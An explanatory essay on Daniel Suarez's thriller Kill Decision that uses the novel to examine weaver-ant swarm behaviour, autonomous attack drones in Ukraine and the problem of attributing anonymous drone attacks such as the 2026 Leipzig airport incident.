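# Daniel Suarez's Kill Decision and the danger of autonomous drone swarms

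## What happens in Kill Decision, and who decides to kill?

*Kill Decision* is a techno-thriller by the American novelist Daniel Suarez, published by Dutton in July 2012. In it, a hidden group builds cheap armed drones that run software modelled on the behaviour of weaver ants and choose their own targets. Before turning to fiction, Suarez worked as a systems consultant to large companies and, according to Mal Warwick on Books, designed software for the defence, finance and entertainment industries. He self-published his first novel, *Daemon*, in 2006 under his name spelled backwards. Dutton reissued it in 2009 and published the sequel, *Freedom™*, in 2010. *Kill Decision* was his third book, and by 2023 he had written seven.

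Suarez got the subject from a hobby drone. In *Drone warfare is coming*, Mary Wakefield's 2012 interview with him in The Spectator, he recalled watching a small quadcopter, a helicopter with four rotors, a couple of years earlier. The way it swerved around obstacles reminded him of a bee pollinating flowers, and it occurred to him that it could slip into many places that are normally out of bounds. He started reading about drones and was surprised at how small and cheap one could be and still be dangerous in war. This led him to read about machines that decide by algorithm whether to kill, which he thought would soon change human conflict.

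### Drones in 2012, and some terms

The armed drones in the news in 2012 were instead remotely piloted. A crew flew them from a distance and decided when to fire. The first chapter of Suarez's *Kill Decision* (German edition, 2013) shows how many people this involves. A Predator system consists of four aircraft, a pilot and a sensor operator. The two people fly twelve-hour shifts over Iraq from an air-conditioned container at Creech Air Force Base near Las Vegas, then drive home to the suburbs for breakfast. Satellites carry the video to a dim hall in Hampton, Virginia, where young airmen watch the screens, sergeants watch the airmen, and officers watch the sergeants.

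A kill decision is the decision to use lethal force against a particular target. On his website's page for *Kill Decision*, Daniel Suarez calls the phrase a military term for the sanction to use such force. A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack before it happens. A lethal autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. That wording follows the US Defense Department's definition, which Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat as the model of the standard view. A UN expert group agreed on a similar definition in 2026, adding that the weapon can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life.

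The standard definition covers more than the phrase "killer robot" suggests. Lundgren and Wood point out that it includes missile interceptors and even landmines, which armies have had for decades. It also includes a human act, because somebody has to switch the weapon on. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), gives the example of a sentry gun that, once a commander turns it on, selects and fires at whatever moves in its area. If the gun kills a man who walks into that area, any account of who decided to kill him has to include both the commander, who never saw him, and the software, which could not understand why he mattered.

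Suarez thought the armies of his day were close to this line. He told Wakefield that two automatic sniper systems were already in place, one between the two Koreas and one on the border of Gaza. Their operators said that a human still approved each shot, but Suarez added that this approval was not technically necessary.

### From Karbala to the container ship

The story opens on the feast of Ashura, when a million Shia pilgrims converge on the shrines of Karbala in Iraq. Air Force staff in Virginia are watching through the camera of an unarmed Predator when a second drone comes in below two thousand feet. It is a Reaper, a larger and much more heavily armed type, with a US Air Force emblem but no tail number or working transponder. A sergeant calls the CIA, which denies that the drone is theirs. The Reaper points a laser at one of the shrines, fires all fourteen missiles into the shrines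 and the crowd, and explodes in the air before American fighters can reach it. Thousands are killed or wounded, and hardly anyone abroad believes the Pentagon's denial.

The colonel in the hall immediately demands to know where the drone's controller is, assuming that there is one. The neuroscientist Stephen Macknik, who reviewed the book in Scientific American's *NeuroSCIence in FIction*, interprets the aircraft in these early attacks as already autonomous, though of a more traditional kind than the later swarm. That autonomy makes only a limited difference to who decided to kill. The machine handled at most the flying and the aiming, while somebody picked the shrine, the holy day and the American markings, and those choices make the massacre useful to the people behind it.

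Meanwhile, bombs have been going off in the United States. One kills a senator from Virginia and six of his staff. Others, according to Fourmilab's *Kill Decision* (2014), hit businessmen on a golf course and military contractors in a building near the Pentagon. The public takes the bombings for terrorism. At a remote American base, another colonel tells a special-operations sergeant, code name Odin, that the terrorism story was planted. Drones carried out the attacks, and the colonel believes that the people who struck Karbala sent them. He explains the term "lethal autonomy" to Odin as drones that steer themselves and make the kill decision with no direct human involvement. He tells Odin to find out who is responsible, and to carry on even if someone orders him to stop.

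Odin is an interesting choice for the job because he has just wrecked a CIA missile strike by warning its target, a tribal elder. He says the elder was widely respected and more moderate than the men who would have succeeded him, and that the aerial pictures probably did not show this. Before any ant-like drone appears, Suarez has used this episode to stage an argument about what a kill decision requires, with a human overruling one because of something he knows from the ground.

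The next victims are people whose work went into the weapon. A team of graduate students at Stanford has written Raconteur, a program that describes events in a video in words. In a test before officials of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the program tracks a woman in a burka who carries a jug into a house and comes out without it, and raises an alarm about an object left behind. The students celebrate, but then their patent lawyer calls to say that their source code is all over the internet, some of it with their comments intact. One of them traces the leak to China, and as the team gathers to discuss it, a laser-guided missile kills them.

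Linda McKinney, a myrmecologist (a biologist who studies ants), is luckier. Odin's team lures her outside just before a missile destroys her quarters in Tanzania, where she is studying weaver ants. They sedate her and carry her off. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Kill Decision*, they also fake her death, both to protect her and to use her as bait for the attackers. Unknown thieves have stolen her computer model of a weaver ant colony from her university's network. Like the students, she appears to have been on a list of targets that only someone who knew where the swarm's software came from could have drawn up.

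The hunt for this someone takes up most of the book, and several people try to mislead the hunters. In Karachi, the team watches workers in a warehouse reassemble crashed American drones, and Odin concludes that the operation is staged to blame Pakistan for Karbala. McKinney escapes from the team's base in an old limestone mine in Kansas City and goes to the FBI. There, a man named Ritter takes custody of her. He claims to be from the Department of Homeland Security, but he belongs to the group that wants autonomous drones legalized and funded. He fails to talk Odin out of the mission, and Odin takes McKinney back.

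In Utah they catch one of the drones just before it can destroy itself, and missiles force them to jump from their plane. At a house in Colorado a sniper kills Hoov, the team's communications specialist, and then the swarm arrives. The survivors escape to Mexico with ten bullets to dig out and parts of two drones that got into their aircraft. They piece the parts together into one drone. McKinney and Odin examine it in an excerpt that TED published, Suarez's *These stupid little bots outperformed any system I've ever seen* (2013). It is a black quadcopter with an aluminium tube frame, off-the-shelf electronics and four crude gun barrels for .38 ammunition. McKinney calls the drones "flying handguns". Odin thinks almost any contract factory in the industrialised world could make them by the thousand.

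Their conversation also shows what people decided in the Colorado attack and what they left to the drones. People had tapped the team's communications, found the house and set the attack on it, but no one told the drones which of the people inside to shoot. The team had worn suits to hide their body heat and armour to disguise their faces and shapes. This fooled the sniper posts in the hills but not the swarm, and McKinney suspects that the drones followed gases in human breath, such as acetone. If she is right, the drones could not tell Odin from a visiting neighbour. They would attack anyone breathing within their reach, and people could control who was killed only by choosing where and when to release them.

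Back in the United States, an informant points the team to Henry Clarke, a public-relations executive, and Marta, the Washington lawyer he answers to. Under threat, the two reveal the location of a site in Pakistan that makes the swarm's chemical signals. Most of the chemicals are already gone, but the team finds signs of larger drones for special tasks. At a Chinese port, they learn that a huge shipment of drones has left on a container ship, the *Ebba Maersk*, whose course will cross that of a US Navy ship. The team commandeers a car carrier to catch it. Odin, McKinney and their pilot Foxy board the container ship by passing as friendly to the swarm, turn it towards a rocky island, and escape alive.

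Here too, people have chosen which navy and which ship to attack, and in which stretch of sea. They leave the killing of each sailor to the drones in the cargo, and they need not be nearby when it happens.

The ending leaves the threat unresolved. The colonel commends the team, and McKinney introduces Odin to her father. Clarke resigns, and just then a missile hits Marta's car, so someone who can order such a strike is evidently still active. The heroes' aim is also modest in the synopsis on Daniel Suarez's website, where they must slow the spread of the weapons long enough for the world to recognise the danger.

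### Who the backers are and what they want

Reviewers who paid attention to the motive place the people behind the drones in the military-industrial complex. Macknik writes of "evil industrialists" high up in it, and the roboticist Robin Murphy, in Robotics Through Science Fiction's *Kill Decision* (2019), traces the drones to one of its members. Some plot summaries instead call the people behind the drones insurgents.

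The novel supports them, but only gradually. Marta turns up at Clarke's house in Georgetown at three in the morning, while the first pictures from Karbala are on television. She asks him what the disaster will do to "our clients" and tells him to note it down as an argument for a surveillance system that they want a committee to fund. She also wants older types of drone to spread to other countries, because otherwise the world will blame America for every strike of this sort. In this scene, from Suarez's first chapter, she talks about the attackers as strangers, so the opening doesn't show her or Clarke doing anything worse than lobbying. Later we learn that they know where the chemical site is, and that the destruction of the warship is meant to persuade the government to fund the companies that build the drones. The book's insurgents are the men Odin fights and bargains with. Terrorists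 are the cover story for the bombings, and calling the drone makers insurgents means accepting something very like it.

According to Scientific American's reviewer, the industrialists have perfected a new way of making war and must now create a market for it. They attack civilians abroad and in the United States, and plant false clues that set already hostile nations against one another until each demands an autonomous air force. Frightened governments will want autonomous drones because an enemy can block the radio link that a remotely piloted drone depends on. In the United States, a campaign to "protect the homeland" with such drones gathers strength after the bombings. The loss of a warship to a swarm of gun-carrying drones would have shown buyers what the weapon could do.

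The book also gives the salesmen a respectable argument. SC World's *Book Review* quotes the line "if we don't build it, someone else will", along with the reply that being able to build something is no reason to do it. The first argument has force outside the novel, since Suarez counted some fifty nations that were developing drones. But in the plot, the people who profit from the fear that someone else will build the weapons are the ones building them. The scheme also reflects Suarez's own worries. He told Wakefield that he expected authoritarian governments or criminal organisations to use robotic killing machines first. He thought democracies would be most tempted to use them in retaliation, and the backers in his plot create the occasion for it.

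### A warning about people

People programmed the drones in Kill Decision, so Murphy's phrase "programmed to do evil" is more accurate than the Kirkus Reviews description of them striking "on their own, not as programmed by humans". "On their own" is fair if it means that no person approves each shot. But in the scene with the rebuilt drone, McKinney explains that such machines "could be coded to identify whatever they're hunting by chemical signature", and people would have to do that coding. She is still guessing that the drones run her model, but if they ran another, somebody would have had to write or steal it. The Kirkus review also says that her findings became the basis of the technology, which hardly fits with machines that nobody programmed.

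*Kill Decision* warns about what people can do to each other once they can hand the last step of killing to machines, and about who gets to know about it. Stories of robot revolt are about a different kind of machine, which the entry *Warfare* treats separately. Such a machine does not yet exist. It would have something like moral agency and act of its own accord, so it might deserve the blame for what it did. Suarez's drones are much less intelligent. They do not turn on their makers or form their own aims, and the disaster at sea would have come from their working exactly as intended.

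Suarez had a political reason for objecting to autonomous weapons. He told Wakefield that democracies should not let weapons kill people by algorithm, though he made an exception for drones that destroy other drones, which he thought necessary for self-defence. He thought war should need the consent of many people who choose to follow, because if robots are enough, a few people can fight secret wars without witnesses. In the novel, for example, a massacre at Karbala on American orders would have had to pass through the hall in Virginia, with its airmen, sergeants and officers, some of whom cry out at the screens when they see it happen. The people who loaded the *Ebba Maersk* needed no such consent, only a factory and a shipping contract.

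By the end, SC World reports, Odin accepts that drone warfare is inevitable and wants the public to discuss and vet the weapons openly. The entry *Warfare* places blame first on the person who decided to use the weapon, but in *Kill Decision* that person has taken great care to stay hidden.

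## Could drones fight like weaver ants, without a human operator?

The swarm in *Kill Decision* requires cheap machines that can gather on an enemy without direction, as weaver ants do, and pick out targets after losing the radio link to their owners. Roboticists have copied ants in simulation since the 1980s, and by 2026 drones in Ukraine were striking vehicles after losing their link. No one has publicly shown a weapon that combines both abilities as Suarez imagined.

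### How a weaver ant colony fights

The African weaver ant, *Oecophylla longinoda*, lives in treetop nests that workers make by pulling leaves together and binding them with silk from their larvae. One exceptionally large colony on Zanzibar had 151 nests in twelve trees and at least 480,000 workers. It would have had a single queen, which laid eggs but did not direct the workers.

Hölldobler and Wilson (1978), in *The Multiple Recruitment Systems of the African Weaver Ant Oecophylla longinoda*, describe how a weaver ant colony defends its territory. The two Harvard biologists housed small colonies from Kenya in potted trees and let them cross a bridge of sticks into a walled arena. The workers marked the floor with drops of fluid from the hind end, working faster where there were no drops, and could tell their own colony's drops from another's. When two colonies entered an arena together,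 the one that had already marked the floor always gained the advantage at first. The biologists then took an arena marked by one colony and put it where a second colony was used to finding its own. The colony that had marked the floor still won.

Foragers normally wander independently. If a forager meets a large intruder and cannot hold on to it, she may chase it for fifteen centimetres or more, dragging the underside of her abdomen over the ground. This releases a pheromone, a chemical that changes the behaviour of others of the same species. Nestmates up to ten centimetres away come over, slow down and gather in a clump, which subdues an enemy much faster than a single ant can. If fights become frequent, a few ants go back to the nest, laying a scent trail and jerking their bodies at the nestmates they meet, who then head for the fighting. The biologists counted five such recruitment systems.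 The other three bring ants to food, new ground and new nest sites. The species also has alarm pheromones.

Hölldobler and Wilson also measured how tightly the ants clumped. They divided the arena floor into 93 squares and counted the ants in each. If ants are scattered at random, the variance of these counts roughly equals their mean. Before the intrusion the variance was 1.4 to 1.7 times the mean, so the ants were already slightly bunched. Five minutes after the biologists let in five ants of another species, it was 4.3 times the mean. The number of weaver ants on the floor had only gone from 86 at the start of the count to 87. So the first response was mostly ants already in the arena moving closer together, and reinforcements came later.

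AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 19* describes the colony's outlying "barracks" nests, occupied mainly by ageing workers, who rush out at intruders as soon as they cross the boundary.

### What roboticists mean by a swarm

On Robotics Through Science Fiction, Murphy defines a swarm as many identical robots of limited intelligence that get a job done through their numbers and do not communicate directly. Most people use the word for any large group of robots, which Murphy calls a multi-robot system. A robot in a swarm may not even be aware of the others. Ants often coordinate without direct communication through stigmergy, which means leaving marks in their surroundings. People do it too when they break branches to show a trail to whoever comes later. *Ant colony optimization* adds that the information is local, so only an insect that visits the marked spot or its immediate neighbourhood can pick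 it up.

Weaver ants only partly fit Murphy's description of a swarm. Their scent trails are stigmergy, but the ants also signal to nestmates directly by jerking their bodies in front of them. The novel's drones, as Murphy describes them, fit the description better.

Murphy considers the book an accurate introduction to the subject, and the best in science fiction. Drones that coordinate by stigmergy need no radio, and without radio signals they are very hard to detect. A drone that found a victim could draw in the others within minutes. The chemistry seems the weakest part of the idea. Weaver ants put their scent on bark and leaves, where it stays, and the signal for nearby intruders worked over about ten centimetres. A quadcopter hovers in moving air and stirs it with its rotors, so other drones would have much more trouble following its scent. The principle does not depend on smell, though,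 so another kind of mark might work.

### A choice that no ant makes

How can a colony settle on one thing when no ant settles it? Biologists have a formula for a simple case. Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues gave a colony of Argentine ants a bridge with two branches that led to the same place. At first the ants took both branches in similar numbers, but eventually the colony settled on one. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, set out the rule that Deneubourg's group fitted to such results. With the letters changed, it is:

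P(A) = (k + A)^n / ((k + A)^n + (k + B)^n)

P(A) is the probability that the next ant takes branch A. A and B are the amounts of pheromone on the two branches, which we can count as the number of ants that have already taken each one. The constant k is the pull of a branch with no pheromone, so the larger k is, the more ants must pass before the pheromone makes much difference. The exponent n sets how strongly the ants favour the branch with more pheromone. If n is above 1, they favour it out of proportion to the difference in pheromone.

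*The Trail Less Traveled* (Lanan, Dornhaus and colleagues, 2012) gives k = 20 and n = 2 for the Argentine ant, based on earlier experiments. The first ant finds no scent and is equally likely to go either way. After ten passages on A and none on B, the next ant takes A with probability 30² / (30² + 20²) = 900 / 1,300, or 0.69. After fifty passages on A and ten on B, the probability is 70² / (70² + 30²) = 4,900 / 5,800, or 0.84. Each ant that takes A makes the next ant more likely to take it, so a lead that a few early ants created by chance becomes the whole colony's choice.

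The individual ants seem to follow a milder rule than this, with no exaggerated preference for the stronger side. Perna and colleagues filmed Argentine ants exploring an empty arena and analysed about 600,000 movements. On average, an ant turned towards the side with more pheromone, by an angle proportional to (L − R) / (L + R), where L and R are the amounts on its left and right. Ants also veer at random. Over many steps, a slight pull to one side makes an ant quite likely to reach the fork on that side, and the researchers showed mathematically that this produces a steep curve like Deneubourg's. In their simulated bridge, about 70 per cent of the ants ended up on one branch.

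The constants matter a great deal too. Lanan and colleagues simulated colonies of up to 2,000 ants with four identical food sources and scored how unevenly the ants used them, from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (all at one source). With k = 20 and n = 2, the median score was 0.026, because the ants' scent was too weak relative to k to influence many of them. With k = 0 and n = 2, it was 0.604. Anyone who built a drone swarm on such a rule would have to test whether the drones spread out or converged, because they couldn't tell from the formula alone.

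Deneubourg's ants were a different species from McKinney's, and they only crossed a bridge. The formula for their choices cannot predict how many weaver ants will converge on an enemy that moves and bites back, but it does show that feedback alone can bring a group to a decision. It doesn't account for whether branch A is the better one, so a group that works this way can settle on a bad choice as firmly as on a good one.

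### The friend pheromone

On the container ship, Odin, McKinney and Foxy wear the pheromone that marks friends, so the drones treat them as friendly even though they have come to stop the attack.

Hölldobler and Wilson did something similar to real weaver ants, using a signal that attracts them. They folded filter paper into ant-sized dummies, injected extract from the gland ants use to mark the site of a fight, and placed the dummies on a colony's territory. Over six trials, the scented dummy drew about nine ants on average, compared with about three for a dummy containing only the solvent. The ants behaved just as they do when a nestmate has met an intruder, although there was none.

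Rules of this kind could protect some civilians. An army could give its own soldiers a friend signal, but it could hardly give one to every civilian in a city without the enemy getting it too. It could instead limit the drones to attacking objects that look military. That would work fairly well for tanks but much less well for trucks, which farmers also drive. A true swarm would also spread its mistakes. If one drone marked the wrong person, other drones that were following their rules correctly would respond to the mark.

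Surrender is harder, because a soldier who surrenders looks almost the same as he did a minute earlier. A designer could program the drones to break off when they detect raised hands, but enemy soldiers would soon learn to raise their hands to get past, and the drones would still attack a wounded man who could not lift his arms. False surrenders deceive human soldiers too, but a person can consider what happened before, or shout an order and see whether the man obeys.

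A drone that ignores all radio signals cannot receive an order to come back. Its owner could leave one channel open for a coded stop signal, but an enemy could jam that channel. If the drones stopped whenever they lost the channel, jamming would defeat them, and if they carried on, the owner could no longer be sure of stopping them. Limits set before launch, such as a boundary or a shutdown time, need no radio link, but they do not let the owner call off the attack early if the two sides agree to a ceasefire after launch.

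### Too much video and a jammed radio

In his 2013 TED talk, transcribed in Amara's *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot*, Suarez gave three reasons why an army would remove the operator despite these problems. He thought deniability was the most powerful, but the other two, video and jamming, are technical and easier to compare with what has happened since.

According to Suarez, the American drone fleet produced 71 hours of video for analysis in 2004 and 300,000 hours in 2011, more than people could review. New camera systems would give a single aircraft up to 65 independent views. Software would have to scan the footage, and soon the drones would direct what people looked at.

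His first figure, 71 hours of filming, looks too low for a whole fleet in a year when the United States was fighting in both Iraq and Afghanistan, so it may be a count of something narrower. The second, 300,000 hours, is less overwhelming than it sounds, since 150 people working 2,000 hours a year could watch all of it once. The new cameras make his case much stronger, because with 65 views for every hour of flight, the same amount of flying would need nearly 10,000 viewers.

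Even so, a flood of video is a reason to automate the watching, but automating the shooting requires a further argument. American forces have so far kept the two separate, at least in their stated concepts. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) explains that AI may help them detect, identify and rank targets, while a person makes the final decision. That person may still depend heavily on the software. An officer who saw only Raconteur's alarm about the jug, and none of the ordinary village life around it, would have very little basis for a kill decision.

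Jamming the radio link is a more direct threat to the operator's role. Macknik wrote in Scientific American that jamming made it "inevitable" that machines would choose targets if uncrewed warfare was to develop further. Suarez cited an American RQ-170 drone that was confused by false GPS signals over Iran in 2011. His example fits less well because the signals were faked rather than blocked, and greater independence alone would not have protected the aircraft. A drone that trusts a false position is in much the same situation as the ants around the paper dummy.

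The war in Ukraine has largely confirmed the argument about jamming. The website Trench Art reports that AI can now steer an explosive drone to its target after the operator has lost contact. Small quadcopters gained this ability on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video in which a drone loses its signal several times and still attacks the target it had locked onto. In such attacks, a person has already made the kill decision and the software only carries it out.

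Some drones avoid jamming by trailing an optical fibre, which keeps the pilot in control to the end. Euromaidan Press calls this the best option so far and says that automatic guidance may be a cheaper one. The word "inevitable" was therefore too strong. Jamming creates demand for anything that works without radio, and if software becomes more common than fibre, price may be a large part of the reason.

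### Drones that choose

Some drones in Ukraine can already select a target as well as finish an attack. Ukrainian units use one called the Hornet against Russian convoys, often far behind the front. Of 13 strike videos that France 24 journalists analysed, nine came from more than 80 kilometres beyond it. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says that the Hornet can recognise a Russian truck or armoured vehicle and select it as a target without a connection to its pilot. When it does this, people have chosen the area and the type of target, but the software chooses the individual vehicle, so the Hornet meets the standard definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a similar division of work in a test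 in Sweden, where the drone picked and bombed its own target but relied on a map that people had drawn.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, has described a much cruder arrangement. In June 2026 New Scientist published his account of a test near the town of Chasiv Yar about two years earlier, in which ten drones in "Terminator mode" cut their communication links, searched an area and killed Russian soldiers. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Drones that worked like this would also have killed a villager or a soldier with his hands up, and nobody could have called them back.

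The story rests on Kokhanovskyy's word. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal. He says the drones sent back no video, so any knowledge of whom they killed must have come from another observer. His company has not repeated the trial. According to Tom's Hardware, one academic concluded that the trial must have shown the military value of keeping humans in the loop. Ukraine bans fully autonomous final targeting of people, but officials have discussed with manufacturers whether to relax the ban. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will push humans out of targeting completely.

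The evidence is better for a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, because investigators had the wreckage. They concluded that operators had sent the drone towards a particular place and left the targeting to software, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Three civilians died. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Both accounts are based on one New York Times investigation, which relied heavily on Ukrainian officials and specialists.

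Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) says that the drone was heading for a petrol station when it crashed into a wall, and that its debris killed the three people. If so, neither the operators nor the software had selected them, and a human pilot might have hit the same wall. *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (Misson, 2026) reports that the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons with no human involved, while some experts think they are safer. One crash cannot settle that dispute, but it does show that an army was willing to try out such software over a city.

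None of these weapons hunts like an ant colony. The closest published examples are groups of Ukrainian drones with software from the company Swarmer that lets them coordinate which one strikes first. In a separate report, Euromaidan Press counts over a hundred such missions but says that swarms of fully autonomous drones have proved far harder to build than expected. By Murphy's definition, even the Swarmer groups are closer to a team than a swarm, because a drone that waits its turn has to take account of the others. The ten drones near Chasiv Yar are even less like a swarm. Kokhanovskyy says each one kills what it sees, and nothing suggests that a drone that found a target drew the others to it, as a weaver ant would.

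## Could an attacker with autonomous drones stay anonymous?

Suarez considered deniability the strongest reason to remove the human operator, meaning that a government can deny an attack and nobody can prove it is lying. The best test of this so far is a failed drone attack on a German airport in August 2026. Germany took four weeks to blame Russia, and most of the published clues would have existed even if the drone had needed no pilot.

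### From stolen designs to anonymous war

Suarez argues that hackers steal advanced drone designs. Because high-tech manufacturing now goes on in most parts of the world, contract factories can copy a successful drone and sell it on the grey market. If one of these copies attacks a city, investigators can identify the type of drone from the wreckage without learning who sent it. In his TED talk, transcribed on Amara, Suarez calls this "anonymous war".

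Suarez made a related point to Wakefield in 2012. Suicide bombers sometimes fail, and a captured bomber may talk about the organisation behind the attack. A drone built from cheap parts that also have civilian uses reveals very little about who sent it. Suarez thought it would also be cheaper. He put the cost of supporting a suicide bomber's family at $10,000 to $50,000, and the price of a good programmable quadcopter at $500 to $800. That makes the drone between 12 and 100 times cheaper, but its price excludes the explosives and the planning, and a hobby quadcopter could carry much less than a person can.

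Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an attack with enough confidence to act on it. Without it, a victim cannot strike back, and attackers who expect to remain unknown have little to fear. Suarez concluded that the advantage would shift from defence to offence, and that military action would become an option for small nations, criminal organisations, companies and powerful individuals. *Swarming Killing Machines*, a note by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots on one of his interviews, describes a future with so many autonomous weapons that nobody can determine who is behind an attack.

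He expected people in high-tech societies to be especially easy targets, because phones, social media and financial records show where they are and whom they know. Software can use such data to map a social group and pick out its organisers. Advertisers use these maps to decide who should get free samples. A repressive government could use such a map to find its leading critics abroad and kill them before their movement had many followers. Governments have murdered exiles with guns and poison, but they usually had to send a person, whom the police might catch.

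Deterrence is less fragile than this argument implies, because attackers can fear discovery without being certain of it. If the punishment would be severe enough, even a one-in-five chance of being discovered may deter a government. A company is even easier to deter because police can reach its offices and bank accounts.

### What autonomy adds

Autonomy and anonymity often go together in Suarez's talk, but either can occur without the other. A pilot in a rented flat can fly an unmarked drone, and an army can paint its flag on a drone that chooses its own targets. A false-flag attack differs from an anonymous one because the attacker makes it look like someone else's work, as in the novel's Karbala strike, which the world blames on the United States. An anonymous attack leaves the victim with nobody to retaliate against, whereas a false flag may lead the victim to retaliate against an innocent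 country. A false flag also takes more work, because the attacker has to hide the real clues and plant convincing false ones.

According to the publisher's description of the novel on Open Library, the drones' autonomy makes the search for the perpetrators "infinitely more difficult". The main reason would be that an autonomous drone can fly without a radio link. A person who flies a drone by radio usually has to transmit, and defenders with the right equipment can locate the source of the signal. An autonomous drone has no pilot to arrest, and whoever released it may be in another country by the time it attacks.

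But a drone can also fly without a radio link and leave the kill decision to a person. An operator can steer it through a trailing optical fibre, or someone can enter the target's coordinates before launch. Coordinates are enough to hit a stationary target such as a shrine, an oil plant or a parked aircraft. Lethal autonomy therefore helps an anonymous attacker mainly against targets that move, such as a ship or a politician.

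Autonomy also gives investigators software to examine. Programmers leave habits and mistakes in their code, and sometimes comments, as the Stanford students do in the novel. An attacker could use public software instead, or have each drone wipe its memory and blow itself up. But in a swarm, the self-destruction would have to work on every drone. Suppose each drone has a 2 per cent chance of coming down intact, independently of the others. With a hundred drones, the chance that at least one comes down intact is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent.

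Suarez could reply that even an intact drone doesn't help investigators if all its parts come from a catalogue, as Odin finds with the one his team rebuilds. The more ordinary a drone is, the less investigators can learn from it, and the attacker has some control over how ordinary it is.

### The perfect crime

Two years after the novel, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler of the Technical University of Darmstadt took deniability further in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014). They argue that an autonomous weapon would be an ideal tool for the "perfect crime". If it has no operator, a victim might blame the producer or the owner, but perhaps nobody can identify either. If it crosses a border, the other side may not know whether this is a mistake or an act of aggression, or who is responsible.

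They compare the weapon to human proxies, including the killers sent out by Hassan-i Sabbah nine centuries ago, the exiles who landed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, the agents in the Lillehammer affair of 1973 and the unidentified troops in Crimea in 2014. Several of these are poor examples of untraceable crimes. The American role at the Bay of Pigs came out almost immediately. At Lillehammer in Norway, Israeli agents shot a waiter they had mistaken for a Palestinian militant, and the police caught several of them. Vladimir Putin acknowledged within two months that Russian soldiers had been active in Crimea, but Russia had already annexed it by then, so a short period of deniability had been enough.

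Englert and colleagues also describe an excuse, based on a theorem about computers, that would work after attribution. In their example, an engineer suspected of sabotage delivers software for a railway switch, and a robot with the complete source code has to decide whether to release her. It should let her go if the code will never send a train onto a track where people are working, and keep her in custody otherwise.

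No program can correctly tell, for every piece of code, whether that code will ever give a particular command. Suppose a checker could. Take any other program and add the dangerous command at the end, so that the command runs only if the program finishes. The checker's answer would then reveal whether that program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this correctly for all programs, so the checker cannot exist. The Darmstadt researchers show that such a checker is impossible even if the engineer guarantees that her software always runs quickly.

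They fear that a government whose drone had massacred people would cite this theorem and call the massacre an unfortunate exception that nobody could have avoided. They are right that this would misuse the mathematics. The theorem is about a checker that has to be right about every possible program. It does not show that a particular drone had to fire at a particular crowd, and the people who sent a drone they could not check are still responsible for sending it. But a government could claim a malfunction without citing a theorem, and the claim would be harder to disprove with no pilot to question.

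### Is attribution easier than Suarez feared?

An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, takes a more hopeful view. Published in 2013 or later, it covers cyberattacks, remotely piloted drones and autonomous weapons. It accepts much of Suarez's premise. A small, precise weapon that is hard to detect may spare bystanders, but those same qualities let its owner deny having used it. In an extreme case, only the attacker would know who was responsible. The essay adds that this could destabilise relations between states, especially if identifying the attacker takes days or months when the victim needs to know within hours.

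Even so, the essay suggests that attackers may be easier to identify than people feared. Experts were getting better at tracing cyberattacks, though still slowly, and even modest air defences could detect the drones of the time. The essay also argues that a ban would not solve the problem, because the people most likely to attack anonymously would ignore it. That is a fair point about a terrorist who already has the drones, but it is weaker in Suarez's scenario, where a contract factory builds them from a stolen design, because a ban could give governments a reason to close the factory.

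The German case supports the essay's claims about attribution and speed. On the evening of 4 August 2026, a drone carrying explosives came down near a Ukrainian Antonov cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle Airport, a hub for supplies to Ukraine and for NATO transport flights. The Ukrainian report *Німеччина назвала двох підозрюваних у дроновій атаці на летовище Лейпциг/Галле* (h.ua, 2026) puts the load at about 1.8 kilograms of Semtex, a plastic explosive, in a vegetable tin. The plane held about 25,000 litres of fuel, but the detonator failed.

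On 1 September the German government blamed Russia. According to ABC News' *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (2026), Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt said the drone's configuration, components, explosives and detonator were familiar from other Russian operations and the war in Ukraine. He said intelligence also pointed to people acting for Russian state bodies, which he did not name. He thought skilled planners had left the execution to "low-level" agents.

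The parts alone would be weak evidence, because Russian drones have come down all over Ukraine and someone who wanted to frame Russia could have obtained similar components. The evidence about people is harder to fake. h.ua reports that by 12 September investigators had identified two suspects through DNA from a glove on the drone's control antenna. *A Russian intelligence operative and a Belarusian petty criminal* (Zoria, 2026) also mentions a scrap of glove on the equipment that flew the drone. One suspect is a Belarusian whose name appears in the case of a 2024 arson attack in Poland. The other is a Russian whom investigators link to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and who allegedly handled planning and logistics. He is now in Russia, so a German court may never test the evidence against him.

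Russia denies responsibility. Putin accused Berlin of falsifying evidence to distract from its troubles at home, and the Russian ambassador spoke of a "hastily concocted provocation" (Höller, 2026, *German government blames Russia for Leipzig airport drone attack with explosives*). Without a public trial, outsiders have to take some of the German case on trust. But Germany could act without a Russian admission. It closed the Russian consulate in Bonn, ended the lease of a Russian cultural centre in Berlin and tightened entry checks, and NATO and the EU backed it.

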